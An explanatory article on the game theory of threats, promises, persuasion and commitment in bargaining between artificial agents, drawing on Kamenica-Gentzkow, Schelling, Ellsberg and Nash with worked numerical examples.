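# Threats, promises and persuasion in bargaining between artificial agents

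## Changing outcomes and changing beliefs

Bargaining is how parties with partly conflicting interests settle on terms when each would rather have some deal than none. An artificial agent is a program that makes and answers offers on an owner's behalf, as when a firm's purchasing program negotiates the price of a shipment with a supplier's program. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, and others negotiate through a large language model. To get better terms, either kind can try to change what will happen to the other side, with a threat or a promise, or change what the other side believes about the world, which is persuasion.

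The counterpart is the agent whose decision a speaker is trying to influence. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they make no deal. For example, the seller keeps the goods, and the buyer keeps the money and perhaps shops elsewhere. A concession is a move to an offer that is worse for the agent making it and better for the other side.

### A single decision

Suppose a seller's agent asks $8,000 for a used delivery van, and the buyer's agent has to accept or refuse. The gearbox may be sound or worn. The buyer's agent cannot tell which, and it assigns probability p to the gearbox being sound. The expected utility (EU) of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

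EU(accept) = p × u(accept, sound) + (1 − p) × u(accept, worn)

EU(refuse) = p × u(refuse, sound) + (1 − p) × u(refuse, worn)

Here u is the value to the buyer of each combination of choice and gearbox. The buyer's agent accepts if the upper sum is larger. More uncertainties would add terms, but the comparison would stay the same.

A promise raises values in the upper line. If the seller adds a year of free servicing, accepting becomes better whatever state the gearbox is in. A threat makes refusing worse by lowering values in the lower line. Persuasion changes p but not the values. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) makes the same distinction. It classes payments and threats of violence as incentives, which change how much someone prefers one action to another, while persuasion influences behaviour by providing information. In Kamenica's model, the receiver knows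 how the sender generates the information, revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence) and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The sender can still benefit. For example, a school that issues only coarse grades may get its students better jobs, even though every employer knows how the grading works.

Framing does not fit this account well. A buyer who reasons as Kamenica's model assumes would treat "$8,500 less a $500 discount" the same as "$8,000". If the wording makes a difference, either it has changed the buyer's values or the buyer does not reason that way.

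*Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) applies both tools to one decision. An employee must choose between project A, project B and a transfer to another team. The manager always wants B. The employee wants whichever project fits better, and assigns a probability of 1/6 to its being B. A project that fits is worth 1 to the employee, one that does not fit is worth −2, and the transfer is worth 0. B therefore has an expected utility of 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × (−2) = −1.5, while A has 0.5. A bonus of 2 for choosing B raises its value to 0.5, equal to A's, without changing the probabilities. Without a bonus, information that raises the probability that B fits to 2/3 makes B worth 0 to the employee, the same as the transfer and more than A.

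The manager cannot raise the employee's probability for B every time, because the probabilities that follow honest disclosures must average to the 1/6 the employee started with. But the manager can announce that A is the better fit on only some of the occasions when it is, and otherwise say nothing, so that silence slightly raises the probability for B. Luo proves that the best policy combines information with payment. Half the time, the manager announces that A fits. The rest of the time, the manager says nothing, which raises the probability for B to 1/3, and offers a bonus of 1. This policy earns the manager 3/4 on average, compared with 5/8 from information alone and 1/2 from payment alone.

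### Threats, promises, warnings and tips

Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade, in *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*, sort statements of the form "if you do this, that will happen" by asking who controls the consequence and whether it is good or bad for the listener. Their "reward" is what most of the bargaining literature calls a promise. In the sale of the van the four kinds might look like this:

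| | Bad for the buyer | Good for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **The seller controls the consequence** | Threat: "If you refuse, I will tell every dealer in town not to sell to you." | Promise: "If you pay $8,000, I will service the van free for a year." |
| **The seller does not control it** | Warning: "If you wait until spring, the new import duty will push prices up." | Tip: "If you buy before April, the city will refund part of your road tax." |

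The scheme matches ordinary usage well. López-Rousseau and Ketelaar, two psychologists whose work Amgoud and colleagues build on, found that these two questions predicted 92% of people's classifications.

Amgoud and colleagues add a condition about the speaker's own interests. A threat has to target something the speaker dislikes, and a promise has to reward something the speaker wants, since otherwise the speaker would have no reason to make them. Warnings and tips don't have to serve the speaker's interests, but a seller's usually do. A seller who warns about spring prices also wants the sale today. This gives the buyer a reason to doubt the warning, but it is still not a threat, because the seller does not control import duties. Amgoud and colleagues suspect that advice against the speaker's own interest, such as a dealer mentioning that a rival sells the same van for less, is more persuasive,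 though they know of no experiment that tests this.

Warnings and tips are persuasion in conditional form. Persuasion also includes plain statements of fact and the evidence for them, such as a mechanic's report that the gearbox is sound. Deception is influence by causing a false belief, as when the seller forges that report. It can occur in any cell of the table. A seller can invent the import duty, or threaten to call the other dealers without intending to do it. The second case is a bluff, which is both a threat and a deception, and it can work as well as a sincere threat. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes on the philosopher Robert Nozick, points out that a successful bluff coerces its victim even when the bluffer had no means of following through.

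### Threats depend on beliefs about the speaker

The bluff exposes a problem with the neat division between moves that change values and moves that change probabilities. When the seller issues a threat, nothing has yet happened to the buyer. All that has changed is the buyer's forecast of what the seller will do. Let q be the probability, in the buyer's estimate, that the seller carries out the threat after a refusal. Then, leaving the gearbox aside:

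EU(refuse) = q × u(refuse, harm) + (1 − q) × u(refuse, no harm)

Credibility is the degree to which the counterpart expects the speaker to carry out a threat or promise, and q measures it. If q is zero, the threat adds nothing to the sum, however terrible the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick's 1969 analysis of coercion requires that the speaker's claim be credible to its target.

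Threats, promises and persuasion all work through beliefs. Persuasion concerns facts that the speaker mostly can't change, such as the state of a gearbox, whereas a threat or promise concerns the speaker's own future conduct, so the speaker has some power to make the belief true.

That control is less useful than it sounds, because the speaker's incentives change once the counterpart has acted. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call a promise or threat non-credible if carrying it out will not be in the agent's interest. They imagine an advanced AI dealing with a person, Alice, who can play Nice or Mean. The AI promises to reward Nice and threatens to punish Mean, but once Alice has played, following through on either would only use up its resources. Alice can foresee this, so neither statement influences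 her.

The way out is commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not take. Schelling's (1956) *An Essay on Bargaining* gives the classic example. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer could lie, but lies are hard to support with evidence. The buyer could also make the claim true by moving the business that made the location attractive, but that would defeat the purpose. Schelling instead has the buyer make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Buying at any higher price would then gain the buyer less than $4,000 and cost $5,000 in forfeit. The buyer shows the seller the contract, and the seller must choose between accepting $16,000 and losing the sale.

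The bet matters because without it, the bargain has no single outcome. If the seller would accept anything over $12,000 for the house, every price between $12,000 and $20,000 is better for both of them than no sale. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, and this bargain has many. If the seller will take no less than $15,000 and the buyer will pay no more, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and the same is true at $18,000. Who concedes therefore depends on what each expects the other to do. According to Schelling, a bargainer concedes because it is convinced the other side will not.

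Commitments can fail. In Schelling's example, the seller might find the third party and pay a small sum to have the bet cancelled. Or the seller might have signed a similar contract at $19,000 the same morning, in which case there is no sale. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists other ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the person making it. Besides binding oneself or putting up a forfeit, one can leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. An artificial agent may have an option that people lack. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could rewrite its own goals so that breaking its word became painful to it, provided that others could observe the change. But an agent that can rebuild trust by editing itself has less to lose from a ruined reputation, so others have less reason to rely on that reputation.

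Size affects credibility too. Amgoud and colleagues count a threat as strong only if the speaker has the power to carry it out, would not be hurt by doing so, and keeps the punishment roughly in proportion to the offence. They cite an experiment by Verbrugge and colleagues in which grounding a child was a more effective threat than returning all the child's presents to the store. Size did not reduce the credibility of promises in the same way. A promise of $100 for good behaviour was as credible as a promise of an evening cartoon. Schelling made a similar point about threats in a footnote, arguing that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. The experiment is about parents and children, and the pattern may well not hold for programs.

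Other threats need no commitment, because the speaker would carry them out anyway. A seller who truthfully says he would rather keep the van than take $7,000 is only reporting an incentive. Whether that is still a threat is disputed. The teaching notes on Nozick describe an employer who announces that the plant will close if the workers vote for a union. If the employer would prefer to stay open but commits to closing in order to sway the vote, this is a threat. If the employer would close regardless and says so only to inform the workers, the notes call it a warning. An employer who would close regardless but says so to sway the vote falls in between. Under Amgoud and colleagues' test, which is cruder and easier to apply, all three announcements are threats because the employer controls the closure.

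### Worse off than what?

Every seller's position amounts to "If you do not pay, I will keep the van," which has the form of a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that threats and ordinary offers share one structure, in which the speaker will bring about some consequence if and only if the counterpart does some act. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the counterpart likes less is worse than a baseline, meaning the situation the counterpart would otherwise be in, and an offer if it is not. A robber is making a threat because a victim who keeps the wallet gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home. The seller is making an offer because a buyer who keeps the $8,000 gets no van and so is no worse off than before.

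This works as long as everyone agrees on the baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes a statistical baseline, what would normally happen, from a moral one, what ought to happen. For the van on the forecourt they coincide, since buyers neither get free vans nor have a right to them. Now suppose the buyer has already paid the $8,000, and the seller demands another $500 before handing over the van. The buyer ought to have the van by now, so by the moral baseline the demand is a threat. But if this seller does the same to every customer, withholding the van is normal, and by the statistical baseline the demand is an offer to release it. Nozick's own example was a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some act. His solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge, which correctly classifies both the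 slave owner's proposal and the seller's demand as threats.

Michael Gorr wanted to go further and let the recipient's preferences settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would prefer free electricity, so on this view a utility that cuts off customers for not paying would be issuing coercive threats. Harry Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened had the speaker never intervened, as a second handout from the same ethics course, *Coercion* (2026), explains. By this test, a merchant who raises prices is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt makes an exception where the buyer badly needs the goods, cannot readily get them elsewhere and faces an unfair price. Withholding the goods can then be a threat. This seems right for a sole supplier of medicine, but it brings back the moral judgement, since somebody has to decide what price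 is fair.

Formal definitions have the same problem. Amgoud and colleagues score consequences as positive or negative, with zero as neutral, and assume that if an action is good for someone, its absence is bad. Every promise then has a corresponding threat. "If you buy, I will add free servicing" yields "if you do not buy, I will not add free servicing", which fully meets their definition of a threat. The assumption implicitly moves the baseline from the buyer's present situation to one with free servicing.

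*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats might be prevented, suggests using as a baseline what the speaker would have done if simply maximising its own utility, which a program could at least try to compute. In the essay's example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob for not pressing a button that would destroy $10,000 of his money and cost her $500. She would never press it without the prospect of payment, so her demand is extortion. A seller who demands payment for a van is trading, because the seller would keep the van if there were no prospect of payment. The test works less well when the buyer has already paid for the van and the seller demands another $500. If no court will intervene, a purely selfish seller would keep both the van and the money, so the test counts the demand as trade.

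The label makes no difference to a single decision, because the counterpart compares the same two sums whether the lower one describes a threat or the absence of a deal. It matters when others are watching or the same parties will meet again. According to the essay, giving in to extortion encourages more of it, whereas accepting a fair trade gives nobody a reason to do harm. An agent can therefore have good grounds for refusing threats that it would give in to if it considered only the current case. But its designer has to choose the baseline first, and an agent that took free delivery as its baseline would refuse to pay for anything.

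## What a threat, a promise or a piece of information is worth

### The price of a threat

Alice's button, from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, would destroy all $10,000 that Bob owns at a cost of $500 to her, and she wants $1,000 for not pressing it. Suppose that both care only about money, that each dollar matters as much to them as the last, and that they will never meet again. If Bob pays, he loses $1,000. If he refuses, he loses $10,000 with probability q, his estimate of the chance that Alice presses the button. Paying is at least as good as refusing when

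q × $10,000 ≥ $1,000

so Bob pays if he puts the chance at 10% or more.

Suppose Alice has committed herself and is certain to press the button if Bob refuses. Let c be the probability that he complies. Making the threat is better for her than staying silent when

c × $1,000 − (1 − c) × $500 > 0

which means that c must be above one third.

Bob's rule leaves out Alice's $500 cost, which matters to him only as evidence of whether she would carry out the threat. Schelling makes the same point about deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*, where he says that how much a threat would hurt its maker need not make a critical difference if the target believes it. Yet *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists, among the conditions for extortion to work well, that the threat should hurt the target much more than the threatener. Both views are consistent with the arithmetic. If pressing the button cost Alice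 $12,000, more than it costs Bob, he would still pay if he thought there was a 10% chance she would press it. But the threat would be worth making only if the probability that he would comply were above 12/13, or about 92%.

Alice does not need to commit to pressing the button every time Bob refuses. If a 10% chance is just enough to make Bob pay, she could leave the decision to a device that has a 10% chance of pressing it after each refusal. A refusal would then cost her $50 on average, and the threat would be profitable if c were above about 5%. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) has a chapter on randomised threats and promises. The drawback is that Bob will refuse if he even slightly underestimates the chance, for example by thinking it is 9%.

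Bob's payment also has to buy him something. Every threat contains a promise to do no harm if the target complies, and Bob may doubt that too. If Alice might press the button after he has paid, with probability r, he risks his remaining $9,000 and pays only when

q × $10,000 ≥ $1,000 + r × $9,000

With r at 5%, his threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%. This is a problem for threats that a machine carries out automatically. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, describes automatic retaliation as the extreme way of making a threat believable, since nobody can decide against carrying it out. Automation raises q, but it also raises r, because a system sensitive enough to react to a real attack will sometimes react to an innocent event.

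The example can be extended by giving Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in reply to hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. For the threat to be worth making, the probability that Bob complies must now be above 71%, rather than one third. Bob's threshold for paying also falls slightly, to about 9%, because retaliating costs him money too. His button therefore protects him by making the threat unattractive to Alice, but if she makes it anyway, he is a little more inclined to pay. It has the same weakness as Alice's button, because once his money is gone, pressing it only costs him another $1,000.

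### Critical risk

Bob's 10% is his critical risk, the economist Daniel Ellsberg's term for the probability of punishment above which a victim should give in. It is one form of risk limit, the highest probability of breakdown an agent would accept rather than take the other side's offer.

Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, calculates the critical risk for the robbery with which Ellsberg opened his lecture on blackmail. In December 1958 a woman handed a New York bank teller a note claiming that her glass held acid and that two men were with her. The teller gave her $3,420. Casselman puts the damage to the teller at 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. Complying is therefore better for the teller if he thinks the chance that she will carry out the threat is above 20/100, or one in five, which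 is the critical risk. A blackmailer can try to raise the victim's estimate above this threshold, or can lower the threshold by demanding less or threatening worse.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the term for a different decision, that of a Soviet government choosing between waiting and launching a nuclear attack. Here the critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which the two options are equally good:

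critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of being struck)

The critical risk is the probability of being struck above which striking first looks better than waiting. If peace is worth 100 and being struck is worth 0, the critical risk is 80% when a first strike is worth 20, and 30% when it is worth 70. A blackmailer wants the critical risk to be low, but Ellsberg wanted it to be high, because a government that thought the risk of being struck too great would attack rather than surrender. He used the idea to criticise a plan to put missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A surprise attack would destroy the missiles, so they would do little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive. But they would make being struck much worse for the Soviet Union, which would lower its critical risk.

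The blackmail calculation leaves out the possibility that the target disarms the threatener. If Bob could break Alice's button for $800, he would do that whenever he put the risk at 8% or more, and he would never pay her $1,000. A threatener therefore earns nothing by demanding more than it would cost the target to disarm them.

### Promises, and who pays when

Now suppose Alice has no button. She wants Bob to give up a delivery slot, which would cost him $1,000, and promises him a reward of x if he does. Let q be the probability, in Bob's estimate, that she pays. He accepts when

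q × x ≥ $1,000

If he trusts her completely, $1,000 is enough. If he thinks she is as likely as not to pay, she has to offer $2,000.

If Bob's estimate is accurate, his compliance costs Alice q × x on average, which is at least $1,000. She therefore profits only if the slot is worth more to her than the $1,000 that conceding it costs him. A promise cannot extract a plain transfer of money, since a dollar is worth the same to both, but a threat can. A threat can be profitable even when the concession destroys value. If the slot is worth only $600 to Alice, Bob's compliance leaves the two of them $400 poorer in total, but threatening him with the $10,000 button is still profitable for her as long as he complies with a probability above 45%.

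*Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion by how each side ranks the outcomes. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter but leave the victim worse off than if there had been no threat, and carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than dropping it. These rankings don't compare the extorter's gain with the victim's loss, so a threat doesn't need to produce a joint gain. A dishonest promise doesn't need to either. If Bob is sure that Alice will pay and she doesn't intend to, she profits from any concession he makes, but only because she deceived him.

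As Slantchev puts it, a threat is costly if it fails, and a promise is costly if it succeeds. Suppose the slot is worth $1,500 to Alice. She can promise Bob a reward of $1,200 if he agrees, or threaten to press the button if he refuses, and she will certainly carry out whichever she chooses.

| Probability that Bob complies | Alice's average gain from the promise | Alice's average gain from the threat |
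|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 | −$300 |
| 30% | $90 | $100 |
| 60% | $180 | $700 |
| 100% | $300 | $1,500 |

If a threat and a promise are equally likely to succeed, the threat is worth more to the sender once that likelihood exceeds about 29%. The sender would lose nothing by making a threat that always worked. A sender who is confident that the counterpart will give in therefore has a selfish reason to prefer a threat, while one who doubts it does better with a promise.

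Timing also affects what threats and promises are suited to. Slantchev notes that a party can issue a threat to stop a counterpart from doing something and then wait, whereas with a promise it has to keep providing the reward for as long as the counterpart refrains, which may make the counterpart stronger. A threat meant to get a counterpart to do something needs a deadline, or the counterpart can delay. A promise gives the counterpart a reason to volunteer proof that it has complied.

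Slantchev's notes also include an example that puts a value on commitment. Two sides in a crisis each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers realistic, each side escalates with 20% probability and has an expected payoff of −0.2. If one side first makes it visibly impossible for itself to back down, it gets 1, because the other would rather lose 1 than 5. The commitment is worth the difference, 1.2, provided the other side has not already done the same.

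### What honest information can achieve

The standard example of persuasion comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to question, but must by law report the full result.

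With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means guilt is exactly 50% likely, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

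He cannot get more than 60. The judge's probabilities after the different possible results have to average to the 30% she started with, just as the employee's did in Luo's example. Each conviction needs a probability of at least 50%, so if she convicted more than 60% of the time, the average would be above 30%. When the receiver starts out below the level it requires,

highest chance of success = starting probability ÷ probability the receiver requires

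A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants.

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's best investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right in 70. Honest information cannot leave her worse off on average than silence, because she can ignore it. A threat, however, can leave its target worse off. Bob's best choice may be to pay, which still leaves him $1,000 poorer than if Alice had never made the threat.

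The ceiling also applies to evidence about threats. Suppose Bob knows that 5% of people with a button like Alice's would press it after a refusal. Honest evidence about her character can raise his estimate to 10% in at most half of all cases. To do better, Alice has to either commit herself, which changes the facts, or deceive him.

The prosecutor gains because bad news leaves him no worse off, since the judge was going to acquit anyway. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender benefits from persuasion whenever the receiver would not otherwise take the sender's preferred action and small changes in belief would not change the decision. In much bargaining over price, however, the buyer's offer rises in proportion to the probability that the goods are sound. Good news then raises the offer by as much, on average, as bad news lowers it, so the seller gains nothing from honest information.

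### Adding payments

*Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2019) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's model by letting the sender pay the receiver. The sender recommends an action, according to a policy announced in advance, and offers a payment that the receiver gets only by following the recommendation. The receiver will follow the recommendations of any policy if each payment covers the difference between what it expects from its best alternative and what it expects from the recommended action.

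*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) uses a used-car example that shows when paying is worthwhile. A dealer has 100 cars, of which 30 are good. At the going price, a good car leaves its buyer better off by 1 and a bad car leaves its buyer worse off by 1. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. Buyers will buy only if a car has at least a 50% chance of being good, so with information alone the dealer can sell 60 cars, as in the prosecutor example, and earn 120.

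Suppose the dealer can also offer discounts. Each additional bad car sold brings in 2 but requires 1 in compensation to buyers, so the dealer should sell all 100 cars at an average discount of 0.4 and earn 160. If selling a bad car were worth only 0.5 to the dealer, discounts would lose money and information alone would be better. Like any promise, a discount is worth offering only if the extra sale is worth more to the dealer than it costs the buyer.

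The duality in the title is a mathematical technique that assigns a weight to each constraint, here the requirement that the receiver be willing to follow the recommendation. For cases without payments in which the available actions look alike beforehand, Dughmi and colleagues find that a selfish sender should recommend the action that maximises its own payoff plus a fixed multiple of the receiver's. If the multiple were zero, the sender would always recommend the action it liked best, and the receiver would ignore it. The best policy uses the smallest multiple at which the receiver will follow the recommendation.

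When there are only two actions and the sender can charge as well as pay, the multiple is always two, whatever the starting probabilities. The sender can charge for advice up to the difference between the receiver's payoff from the recommended action and its payoff from the other. These two payoffs add up to the same total whichever action the sender recommends, so maximising the difference is the same as maximising twice the recommended action's payoff.

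Applying this result would leave the judge worse off, although it looks generous to the receiver. The prosecutor would recommend the correct verdict every time and charge her its full value, earning 130 per 100 defendants instead of 60. She would be left with 0, whereas she had 70 with no advice. She can't avoid the fee by ignoring him, because she owes it whenever her verdict matches his recommendation. Since she can't decline the charge, it is more like a threat than persuasion.

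Dughmi and colleagues consider charges less natural than rewards. If the sender can only reward, and the actions look alike beforehand, the best policy is either the same as with unrestricted payments or uses no payments at all. Luo's manager did best by combining information with a bonus, but faced three options that did not look alike.

### When the sender can cheat

Unlike the prosecutor, a car dealer who inspects its own stock can misreport the results. Lin and Liu consider the case where buyers see only how many cars pass and how many fail. With the best honest policy, the dealer passes the 30 good cars and 30 bad ones. But it could instead fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The totals would be the same, so buyers would notice nothing, and the dealer would still sell 60 cars while keeping 30 good ones worth 1 each. Its earnings would rise from 120 to 150. Buyers who foresee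 this stop trusting a pass, and the dealer sells nothing. No other policy does better, because whenever one message leads to sales and another does not, the dealer gains by swapping good cars for bad.

A school that grades its students, by contrast, can be credible. Suppose 30% of students are able, employers want at least a 50% chance of an able one, and the school gets 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one. The school would lose by passing weak students in place of able ones, so employers can trust its grades. The prosecutor is also credible, because he values all convictions equally and so gains nothing by swapping defendants. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible in this sense when the sender's payoff does not depend on the facts.

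This only works if the receiver can see the overall mix of messages. A buyer who meets a seller once sees one message and has nothing to compare it with, so even a seller that values all deals equally can report good news every time.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers intermediate cases. With some probability, an official report goes out as designed. Otherwise the sender replaces it with any message it likes, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. Suppose the prosecutor can replace one report in ten. He will replace it with an incriminating one, so under his original investigation an incriminating report makes guilt only 47% likely, and the judge acquits. If he makes the official investigation slightly stricter, he can get back to 60% convictions. But once he can replace more than three reports in seven, the replacements alone incriminate more than 30 innocent people in every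 100 defendants. No official investigation can then make an incriminating report convincing, and he gets no convictions.

### How far the assumptions hold

These calculations assume that each side knows what the other values. In practice Alice would have to guess. Suppose she is certain to press the button if Bob refuses, but for all she knows his estimate of that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If she demands $1,000, Bob refuses 10% of the time and she earns $850 on average. Her most profitable demand is $4,750, which earns about $2,256 on average, but Bob refuses it almost half the time and she then destroys his money. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same tradeoff between states, where demanding larger concessions carries a greater risk of war. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* reworks the idea of critical risk for nuclear crises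 in which neither side knows the other's values. It lists the conclusion that the side with the greater resolve will prevail as one of the inconsistencies of earlier analyses.

Persuasion is even more sensitive to such errors, because the best policy leaves the receiver only just willing to do what the sender wants. Suppose the judge minds convicting an innocent person twice as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least two thirds likely. A prosecutor who knows this can still win convictions in 45% of cases, but one who assumes that a 50% probability of guilt is enough wins none. Robertson finds that persuasion benefits the prosecutor even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion.

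The sender may also not know what probability the receiver starts with. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, that rate is compatible with anywhere from 20% to 70% of defendants being guilty. The two sides may also disagree about the starting probability. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give conditions under which such disagreement lets the sender gain from persuasion in almost every case, even where the sender would gain nothing if they agreed. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* applied the model to worries about persuasive AI, and the discussion raised the more basic difficulty that in most real situations it is practically impossible to list the possible states of the world.

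The value of money is rarely linear, either. Losing his last $1,000 would hurt Bob more than losing his first. If the value of money to him is the square root of what he has, paying lowers it from 100 to about 94.9, and it drops to 0 if Alice presses the button. His critical risk falls from 10% to about 5%. The same curve makes uncertain promises slightly less attractive. If Alice has an even chance of paying a reward, Bob now needs it to be about $2,053 instead of $2,000. Aversion to risk therefore strengthens threats and weakens promises. A company's purchasing program, for which $1,000 is a small sum, would be closer to the linear case if its designers wrote its goals that way.

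If others are watching, or the two will meet again, both Bob's and Alice's costs change. Suppose paying would encourage further demands that cost Bob another $2,000. Giving in then costs him $3,000, so he should refuse unless he puts the risk at 30% or more. Alice's costs could rise or fall. Carrying out the threat would make her next one more believable, and if that were worth $600 to her, she would press the button after a refusal even without a commitment. But she would also lose any future trade with Bob, and perhaps with others who heard about it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says these effects are probably bad for the threatener in most cases, though this is far from clear.

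Finally, Bob's rule assumes that Alice has already made her threat. If she knows that he pays whenever the risk reaches 10%, the rule gives her a reason to threaten him. If she knows that he would refuse at any risk, a threat can only lose her $500. Against strangers, her $1,000 demand stops being profitable once two thirds of them refuse on principle. But before Bob settles on a policy, Alice can adopt one of her own and commit to pressing the button. According to the essay, it isn't obvious which of them should back down, even if both are programs that can read each other's source code.

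## How threats change concessions and equilibrium

Alice named a price, and Bob could only pay it or refuse. In most bargaining the price is also negotiable, and a threat can change it without an ultimatum by changing what each side would have if talks failed. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide. Each agent values every unit equally, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

### Dividing ten units

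The usual prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. In the survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, it is the division that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the agents get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get at the disagreement point. Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The agents waste nothing, and agents in identical positions get the same. Changing the scale on which either agent measures its utility makes no difference, and neither does removing divisions that they would not have chosen anyway.

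With 10 units to share, the product is largest when both agents gain equally over the disagreement point, so

first agent's share = 5 + (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

If both agents would get nothing without a deal, they split the units 5–5. If the first agent can commit to an action that would leave it with −1 and the second agent with −5 should talks fail, the formula gives 7–3. Each agent is then 8 units better off than without a deal, and the first has gained 2 units from the threat without having to carry it out.

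Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, made the choice of threat part of the theory. Each agent first makes a binding threat about what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats fix the disagreement point for the bargaining that follows. Nash's 1950 version of the paper, written for the RAND Corporation, describes two ways to reach the solution, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

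In the division of 10 units, the first agent wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and the second wants it to be as small as possible. Their interests are therefore directly opposed when they choose threats, although both want a deal. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement. Suppose the second agent has an action that would cost the first 3 and itself 2. If both agents make their threats, the disagreement point is (−4, −7) and the split is 6.5–3.5, which gives the second agent half a unit more than it would get without its counter-threat.

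A threat improves the first agent's share only if carrying it out would hurt the second agent more than the first. Threatening an action that would lower the first agent's payoff by 6 and the second's by 5 would reduce the first's share to 4.5. Alice's ultimatum did not have to meet this condition, because Bob could not haggle. When the target can haggle, the threatener's wish to avoid carrying out the threat weakens its position.

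Nash's solution with threats can leave an agent worse off than if the two agents had never been able to bargain or make binding threats. If the threat would cost the second agent 15 instead of 5, the formula gives 12 and −2, so the second agent hands over all 10 units and adds 2 of its own. Without bargaining or binding threats, the first agent would have had no reason to harm the second agent. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) likewise finds that the solution can give worse outcomes than an equilibrium without cooperation.

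The first agent could also get 7 units by persuading the second that it, the first agent, would get 4 units elsewhere if talks failed. The disagreement point is then (4, 0), and the formula again gives a 7–3 split. But if talks fail, the threat leaves the agents with a combined payoff of −6, whereas a real alternative leaves them with 4.

### Who concedes

Nash's formula gives the final division but not the steps that lead to it. The economist Frederik Zeuthen described a series of steps in 1930, and Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, connected them to Nash's solution. Under the Zeuthen-Harsanyi rule, the agents' risk limits decide who concedes. In the form given by Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, an agent's risk limit is

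(value of own proposal − value of other's offer) ÷ (value of own proposal − value of disagreement)

The agent with the lower limit makes the next concession, because it can tolerate less risk.

Suppose the first agent proposes 8–2 and the second proposes 4–6. With nothing to fall back on, the first agent's limit is (8 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.50 and the second's is (6 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.67, so the first concedes. The threat and the outside option both reverse this:

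| Disagreement point | First agent's limit | Second agent's limit | Who concedes | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 | First | 5–5 |
| (−1, −5), the threat | 0.44 | 0.36 | Second | 7–3 |
| (4, 0), the outside option | 1.00 | 0.67 | Second | 7–3 |

The threat makes both agents less willing to risk a breakdown, but it affects the second more. The outside option does not change the second agent's limit, but it raises the first's to 1, since an agent that can get 4 elsewhere loses nothing by refusing an offer of 4.

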